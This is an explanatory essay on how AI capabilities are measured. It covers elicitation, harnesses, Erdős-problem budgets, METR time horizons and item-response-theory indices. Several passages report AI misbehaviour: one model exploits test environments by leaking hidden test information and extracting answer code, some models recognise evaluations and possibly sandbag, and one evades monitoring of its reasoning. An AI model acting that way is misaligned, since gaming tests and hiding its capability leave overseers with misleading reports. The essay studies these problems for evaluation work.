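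Other models succeed only with a special harness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers have no access to the harness behind the higher one. An accurate claim names both the model and the harness. To find out how much the harness contributes, a tester can run a weaker model in it. If that model also succeeds, the harness probably accounts for much of the success.

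### Elicitation and the lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability. Testers can add worked examples to the prompt or ask the model to reason step by step, and Harding and Sharadin report that both methods are now ubiquitous. Testers can also give the model tools, a larger budget, several attempts or further training. Technical settings also affect scores. On a set of abstract puzzles, models did significantly better when researchers changed how the software split the text into tokens.

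A model's ability can go unnoticed because nobody has asked it the right question. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open mathematical problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a report that two other models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. The people who tried this already knew that the problem was solvable, which helped them choose what to ask. Still, if the report is right, at least one of these apparently new abilities existed before Astra.

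Giving a model more tools doesn't always improve its results. For the Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom gave the models an agent that could delegate work to copies of itself, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Neither had improved accuracy over a basic agent on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, but they included both in case future models could make better use of them.

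A test score is normally a lower bound on a model's capability, because the model might do better under conditions the tester didn't try. But memorised answers, weak tests, lucky samples and cheating can all push a score above the model's capability.

Counting refusals as successes also gives a rough upper bound on what a model can do. OpenAI does this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document published with the model) because refusals can make scores on dangerous subjects too low. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15 would score 60% without this adjustment and 75% with it. The true figure is probably between the two, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. The 75% is an upper bound only with respect to refusals, because a better prompt might also have corrected some of the 25 wrong answers. The adjusted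 score is also a poor basis for comparing models, because a model that refuses more questions can appear more capable.

### What a pool of models can do

Most benchmarks report one model's result from one run. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much better existing models could do if someone chose the best model for each question. It ran 21 models 10 times on every question in 16 benchmarks, which covered fields such as coding, medicine and reasoning.

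The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Choosing the best model for each question raised this to 88.8% and cut the error rate by an average of 54%. A perfect judge that could recognise a correct answer among 10 answers from every model would raise the average to 95.2% and cut errors by 82%.

Both percentages are averages of the reductions on the separate benchmarks, which gives a lot of weight to benchmarks where the best model already made few errors. On a C++ programming benchmark, choosing the best model for each question raised the score from 95.1% to 99.3% and cut errors by 86%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score rose by about twice as many points, from 40.8% to 49.0%, but errors fell by only 14%. When the reductions are calculated from the average scores instead, they are about 36% with the best choice of model and about 73% with the perfect judge.

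The first of these estimates needs to be corrected for luck. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After 10 attempts each, the most successful model will have answered correctly about 8 times on average, by chance. A researcher who picks that model and reports its result would conclude that 80% is achievable, although no choice of model can do better than 50%.

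More answers per model reduce this error. Fowler and colleagues calculated how their estimate fell as the number of answers grew, and extended the curve to estimate where it would level off. They compared the results with a second method, a statistical model based on each question's difficulty and topic and each model's aptitude for that topic. On average, the uncorrected method overestimated accuracy by only 1.2%, but it did so by more on some benchmarks. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, the correction lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%. The researchers had only ten answers to work with. In their simulations, the error followed a simple curve only from about 50 answers onwards, so they had to fit a more flexible one.

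The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance". This figure describes a pool of 21 models with a perfect, free judge, and no single model in the study has that capability. Running the whole pool also raises the average cost about 55-fold, from $0.17 to $9.34. A perfect judge also makes guessing look like ability. For example, GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the pool reached 100%, has four options per question, so someone who guessed at random 10 times would pick the right one at least once in 94% of cases.

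The study is better evidence of what people could achieve with existing models in fields that have a reliable checker, such as programming or formal mathematics. It also shows that the best single model's score on a benchmark is a poor guide to the limit of current AI, because different models fail on different questions.

### How budget changed the Erdős results

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each made one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 for $218 and problem 126 for $247. Its other attempts reached the $300 limit, so its score depends on where Epoch set that limit.

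An accident during the run shows how much the spending limit affects the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. In another attempt, the model disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom removed this solution from the score because it had cost more than $300. The run therefore scores 2 of 68 (3%) with a $300 limit and 3 of 68 (4%) with a limit of about $550. The correction isn't perfect, because the display the model worked with overstated its remaining budget.

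Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

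By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model can solve problems 74 and 126, which it solved every time. For problems 548 and 571, there is proof that a solution is possible but little evidence that the model finds one reliably. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. These figures don't measure how many solutions each extra dollar buys, because the setups and the number of attempts varied.

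Even with an unlimited budget, the score would leave out some of a model's ability, because the model has to write its proof in Lean, which can be far more work than finding the argument. Epoch cites another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive an established result that the Lean library lacked.

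By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI lists solutions from outside the benchmark separately from models' scores. The 3% score therefore reflects what one model did once for $300, while the 17 includes problems solved by anyone, using any method.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

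Showing that a model can't do a task requires strong elicitation, since otherwise a better prompt or a larger budget might reverse the result. It also requires enough trials. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 5% and 60 attempts, this is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, so 60 failures in a row are just enough to rule out a 5% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 failures in a row. As a rule of thumb, the highest success rate not ruled out by *n* straight failures is 3/*n*.

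The unsolved Erdős problems had far too few trials each to support such a claim. GPT-6 Astra made 172 unsuccessful attempts across 56 problems, two to five on each. Three failures on one problem still allow a success rate as high as 63%, and five allow one as high as 45%. Treating all 172 attempts as trials of a single task would hide the differences between problems.

Attempts that share a fault aren't independent either. If the harness lacks a software package that the task requires, the model will fail 60 times for the same reason, and the tester will learn no more than from one failure.

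Finally, the tester needs reason to think the model was trying. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped establish that such underperformance was unlikely. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

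Written reasoning can be good evidence on hard tasks. In a separate experiment, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used one. But this method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

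### Models that recognise tests

Models can often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test tasks tend to be tidier than real requests, and some contain obvious traps. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and in particular may perform below its ability. Doing this deliberately is called sandbagging.

The clearest evidence concerns behaviour rather than capability. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's model objected to being tested, or refused to answer, in about 13% of cases, and generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals that had responded to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so awareness of being tested had contributed to its good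 results. It didn't account for all of them, since the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone.

Developers still report the problem in their newest models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found such awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. That figure can't be compared directly with the 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the testers used different tasks and counted different things.

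OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to the company's system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Thezvi suspects sandbagging, meaning that the model deliberately underperformed. That would explain the results, but so would differences between the tests or in how often the model refused to answer. Even if a model recognised a test, it may not have held back. To show that it did, testers would have to find that it does better on the same tasks once they remove the signs of a test, or after brief training that rewards full effort without teaching the subject.

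A model that shows no sign of knowing it is being tested isn't necessarily safer to test. METR (2026) finds the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because it suggests OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. It believes outsiders can't settle this with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

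### When a score is too high

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

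The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A smaller example shows why the numbers differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts the cheating attempts as failures, 40% if the tester discards them, and 70% if the tester counts them as successes.

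METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. The model did not do the task, and a customer would not have received working software. Using the same rule for every model also keeps results comparable. But the model might have solved some of these tasks without cheating if the shortcut had not been there. Under the conditional analysis, a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model couldn't do the task if it wasn't trying to do it. The 11.3 hours are therefore best read as a low estimate.

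Counting cheating as success makes sense if the question is whether the model can reach a goal by any available means. Breaking into a test environment takes skill that matters for security, but it isn't the skill the tasks are meant to measure. Copying an answer from a hidden file is little evidence that the model could have written the software. Counting cheating as success therefore gives a high estimate of what the model can do honestly, because the model is scored as if it would have solved every task on which it cheated.

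Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions and would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the discarded attempts would have been failures, and leaving them out makes the estimate too high. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR would also lose results from some of its most informative tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. This helps explain why the interval for the 71-hour estimate reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

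A better remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Clearer instructions may also help. METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak support because it shows what to expect from a typical new model and can't reveal an unusually capable one.

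## Measuring task difficulty by human working time

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are all 50% time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed this measure because a benchmark percentage means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks, and because benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models of very different strength. Provided that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models, human working time can place GPT-2, from 2019, and the reasoning model o1, from 2024, on one scale, which no ordinary benchmark could do.

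### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR's first suite contained 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between 1 minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied 7 machine learning research tasks, each meant to take 8 hours. The other 66, called software atomic actions, take people 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure early models that fail all longer tasks.

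| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-processor code to make a trading simulator 30 times faster |

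A program scores every attempt. METR groups similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, into families. A model that can make one crossword can probably make another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of four then counts twice as much as a single task instead of four times as much.

The human times for the HCAST tasks come from professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the models, had their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. For the shortest tasks, the times come from METR's own staff, who used a web application that stopped the clock when they chose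 an answer.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and METR leaves out the rest. For 21 HCAST tasks without a valid timing, researchers estimated the time, partly from informal trial runs.

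METR used a different rule for RE-Bench because the human testers had to get the best result they could, not finish quickly. It set the human time for these tasks at 8 hours. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours.

### From test runs to a horizon

In the original study, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, with the same tools the human testers had. Its current procedure uses six runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first chooses a harness using a small, separate set of tasks and fixes any technical faults. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens and uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating.

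Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)))

Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve to the observed successes and failures gives the values of *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, task length affects *p* only through the ratio of *h* to *t*, so going from a 1-hour task to a 2-hour task lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

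Suppose a model has a horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 16-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, which is two doublings, so *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. On a 1-hour task, two doublings below the horizon, the model succeeds about 77% of the time. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which requires a task ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about one-fifth as long. The 80% horizon is therefore about 48 minutes.

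These numbers are realistic. Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.7.

To estimate the uncertainty, METR randomly resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the runs on each task, then refits the curve. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Much of this error is shared across models. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, the estimated horizon will be too long for every model near that level. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's horizon.

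### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

It also doesn't mean that the model succeeds at every task shorter than two hours. In the example above, the model with a 4-hour horizon still fails about 8% of 15-minute tasks. Tasks of the same length also vary a lot in difficulty. For example, METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

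Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If a system's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, and the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. This consistency limits how much repeated attempts help. If a model had a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon, five independent attempts at a task would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But if it can do half of those tasks and not the other half, making five attempts at each solves no more tasks than making one.

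The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can do. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the code or its history. On a few tasks from METR's software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a job that takes a contractor 10 hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and 2 hours. METR adds that most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

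Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

### Running out of long tasks

A suite can only measure a model's horizon if it contains enough tasks that the model fails. Most of the tasks in METR's original calculation took contractors 8 hours or less, according to its progress report for February 2026 (METR, 2026). In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The extra tasks made the estimates for recent models more precise. Individual models' horizons also shifted, mainly because of the change in tasks and random variation between runs.

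METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following its data too closely. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR cited this as an example of its results becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models reached the suite's longest tasks.

The tasks were the main source of uncertainty. METR pointed out that about 230 tasks had to cover lengths from 1 second to more than 20 hours, and that none took longer than 30 hours. If most tasks of a certain length are about machine learning, for example, a model that is good at machine learning will get a longer horizon. METR estimated that the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction.

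The uncertainty was larger for the best models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended.

The formula shows why a few long tasks can't give a precise estimate of a model's horizon. With five 24-hour tasks and a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about two on average, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would solve three or four. A fourfold difference in horizon therefore adds only one or two solved tasks, which could easily be luck. Results on shorter tasks help narrow the estimate, but only if the curve has the same shape for long tasks as for short ones.

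In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It also noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite, which has very few tasks that long.

Adding long tasks to a suite takes a lot of skilled work because people have to do each task to measure how long it takes. About half of the attempts by METR's first testers succeeded. At that rate, three successful timings take about six attempts. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, a 40-hour task requires about 240 hours of work, and a task of one working month (167 hours) requires about 1,000. The human attempts for METR's entire first suite took 2,529 hours.

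### The update of November 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The details here come from press accounts. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement, on which models did worse than on coding.

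Estimated human times are weaker evidence than measured ones, and they can distort comparisons between models. Kwa and colleagues found this earlier when they calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, for which annotators had guessed how long each repair would take. The guesses were too low, especially for the easiest tasks, which shortened the horizons of weaker models and made progress look faster than it was. In the new suite (TH2), METR's estimates for the longest tasks are in doubt. If they are too high, the newest models' horizons will be too long.

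Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that The Information reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that refers to the 50% horizon and a 40-hour week, it is two and a half times the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in May. But the figure is round and has no uncertainty interval, and Faisal's account of it is third-hand.

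The table combines these estimates with the figures Lee gives for older models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds | METR, reported by Lee |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | METR, reported by Lee |
| o1 | 40 minutes | METR, reported by Lee |
| GPT-5 | about 3 hours | METR, reported by Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | METR, reported by Lee; interval 5 to 66 hours |
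| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | METR; beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | METR, counting cheating as failure; interval 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Press account of the November update |

The rows are not all based on the same tasks. For example, the figure for GPT-5 is higher than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR gives elsewhere. Such differences are far too small to explain the rise from seconds to many hours, but the order of the last four models is uncertain.

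### Whether working time measures difficulty

*The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers the whole idea of measuring difficulty in hours flawed. One task, writing code that processes payments and matches them across time zones and currencies, has a 3,000-word specification and takes experts 23 hours 37 minutes on average. A person may need that long because there are so many rules to write, even if none of them is hard. For a model that writes code quickly, the task might be easier than a ten-minute puzzle that depends on one insight.

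Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of the time a task takes humans and how often models failed it. This is strong evidence that human time predicts difficulty for AI across the suite as a whole. But the tasks range from seconds to 30 hours, and with such a wide range the correlation can be high even if human time predicts little among tasks of similar length.

Nguyen and Fithian looked for such gaps by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. The straight line assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. They estimated each task's difficulty from which of the 26 AI systems solved it. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore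 much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. On all 12 measures they used, the new curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a version of METR's formula did. Most of this improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The best current models are far beyond this flat region, but the curve could flatten or steepen again for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new tasks should follow the same straight line. A rise from 16 hours to a week could therefore be a larger or smaller step in ability than an earlier rise by the same factor.

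They also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's horizons. So METR's chart may show relative progress on these tasks well, even where the hours are misleading.

This evidence doesn't show that human time measures difficulty for other kinds of task. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where human time was only weakly related to AI success. They also cite a study that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The reply to Marcus and Davis therefore holds for METR's software tasks, but it doesn't justify quoting a horizon in hours for AI in general.

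### Who the testers were

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Nguyen and Fithian say that each task usually had about four human attempts. In TH1.1, 29% of tasks had no valid timing, so METR used an expert's estimate. Most of the testers had attended leading universities, and a different group might have produced quite different times.

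If all the human times were twice as long, every horizon would double, because the formula depends only on the ratio of human time to horizon. The growth rate would stay the same. Mismeasuring all the human times by the same factor would therefore greatly affect the claim that a model can do a 12-hour task, but not the claim that horizons are growing exponentially.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to measure such errors. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' intervals by 14%. Shifting all the times by as much as individual testers typically differ changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is an unreviewed blog post, and AI wrote practically all of its code, but the author has published the code.

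METR also introduces an error by dropping failed attempts. Someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed longer than that to finish, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. The testers' unfamiliarity with the code has the opposite effect, because they take longer than an experienced employee would.

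The trend itself could be biased if stronger testers worked on the harder tasks. The human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks. This would understate the horizons of recent models relative to older ones, and real growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### How few tasks decide a score

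Most of the information about a model's horizon comes from tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and there may be very few of them. *How to game the METR plot* criticises people for drawing large conclusions about AGI, or about competition between countries and companies, from just 14 samples.

Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people 1 to 2 hours. METR still put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks in the 2-to-4-hour range. The fitted curve has to fall smoothly, so these failures lowered the curve for shorter tasks too, where it no longer matched the data. A few easier tasks in the 2-to-4-hour range could have given the same model a noticeably longer horizon.

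Having so few tasks also makes the measure easier to game. Suppose a model solves 7 of 14 tasks near its horizon, and its developer then trains it on material similar to 3 of the 7 it failed. If it now solves those 3 too, its success rate rises from 50% to 71%. With a slope of 0.6, that would correspond to a horizon nearly three times as long. The actual effect would be smaller, since the fit also uses tasks of other lengths.

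METR keeps most of its tasks private, but it has published some examples and described the subjects, so developers could still train on similar problems. A longer time horizon that results from such training is accurate if the model has become better at software work in general. If the model has improved on only a few kinds of task, the time horizon overstates its ability, and only new tasks of other kinds would reveal this.

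The larger suite of January 2026 reduced the problem but did not remove it. METR's repeated runs do not help much either, since they usually have the same result.

### Why 50%

A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. Witkin notes that METR's charts for an 80% success rate show much shorter tasks, and thinks even these charts are easy to overinterpret. In METR's original study, the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

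METR chose 50% partly because higher rates are harder to measure. If a tester has *n* independent tasks on which a model's success rate is *p*, the standard error of the corresponding task length, in doublings, is approximately

1 / (β√(*n* *p*(1 − *p*)))

Measuring a horizon to a given precision takes the fewest tasks when the success rate *p* is 50%. A 99% horizon requires about 25 times as many. Those tasks would also have to be very short, because the model in the earlier example, with its 4-hour horizon, would have a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds. METR says it's hard to design tasks that short and to time people on them reliably. If just one task in 50 were broken and rejected correct answers, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

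METR argues that choosing a 50% success rate makes little difference to the trend, because 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. If the model gave every AI system the same slope, β, the two horizons would have to grow at the same rate, because their ratio depends only on β. METR's original analysis allowed each system its own slope, so the similar growth is a finding from the data. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend, but it hasn't measured them.

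The appropriate success rate depends on the consequences of failure. A company that can check code automatically may find a model useful even if it fails half the time. If an undetected mistake would be expensive, the 80% horizon is more relevant, though the model would still fail about one in five tasks of that length.

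## Putting many benchmarks on one capability scale

Timing skilled people on long tasks is slow and expensive, and most benchmarks don't include such timings, but they do have published scores for many models. A latent capability score combines these scores into a single number per model, so that a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be compared on the same scale. "Latent" means that the number is inferred from the test results by a statistical model rather than observed directly.

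No single benchmark can measure such a wide range of capability. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark also can't distinguish between models if it is too hard for all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles.

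### How item response theory joins the tests

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, places both on the same scale, and estimates them together from the right and wrong answers. Two people can then be compared even if they answered different questions. Ho and colleagues apply this idea to AI models, with a whole benchmark taking the place of a question:

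score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the capability of model *m*, and *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The logistic function σ turns the difference between them into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope α<sub>*b*</sub> determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. It is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the model's horizon as the capability and the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.

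Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | – | 50% |

If both slopes are 1, B's 88% on the old test puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty, since σ(2) is about 88%, and A's 50% puts it exactly at that difficulty. B's 12% on the new test puts it 2 units below that test's difficulty, since σ(−2) is about 12%, and C's 50% puts it exactly at that difficulty. C is therefore 4 units more capable than A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts the missing scores as 98% for C on the old test and 2% for A on the new one.

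The result depends on the slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, C would be only 1 unit ahead of B. Estimating the slopes requires several models that took both tests. Using more than one model to link the tests also helps because any error in B's scores affects the comparison of A and C. If B had seen some of the old test's answers in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, its lead over A would be only 1 unit, and C's lead over A would shrink from 4 units to 3.

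Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. They then used a standard fitting method to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

The estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, on which almost every model still scores near zero. Scores that low are about as consistent with a very hard test as with an extremely hard one, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. The formula is also only approximate near the top and bottom of the score range. For example, random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, and a benchmark with faulty tasks may have a ceiling below 100%.

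### What a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means

Researchers have to choose the scale's zero point and unit because the data don't determine them. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

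Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. The index uses a different zero and unit from the paper's scale, so o3 scores 2.51 on the paper's scale and about 147 on the index. A model with 150 points isn't twice as capable as one with 75.

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI keeps old tests such as GSM8K and WinoGrande in the index, even though they can no longer separate the best models, because they extend the series back to early models and connect those models to later ones.

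According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress by the leading models. Differences in points also correspond to differences in test results. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano, at 139 points, solved 8% of the private problems in an early version of FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini, at 142 points, solved 19%.

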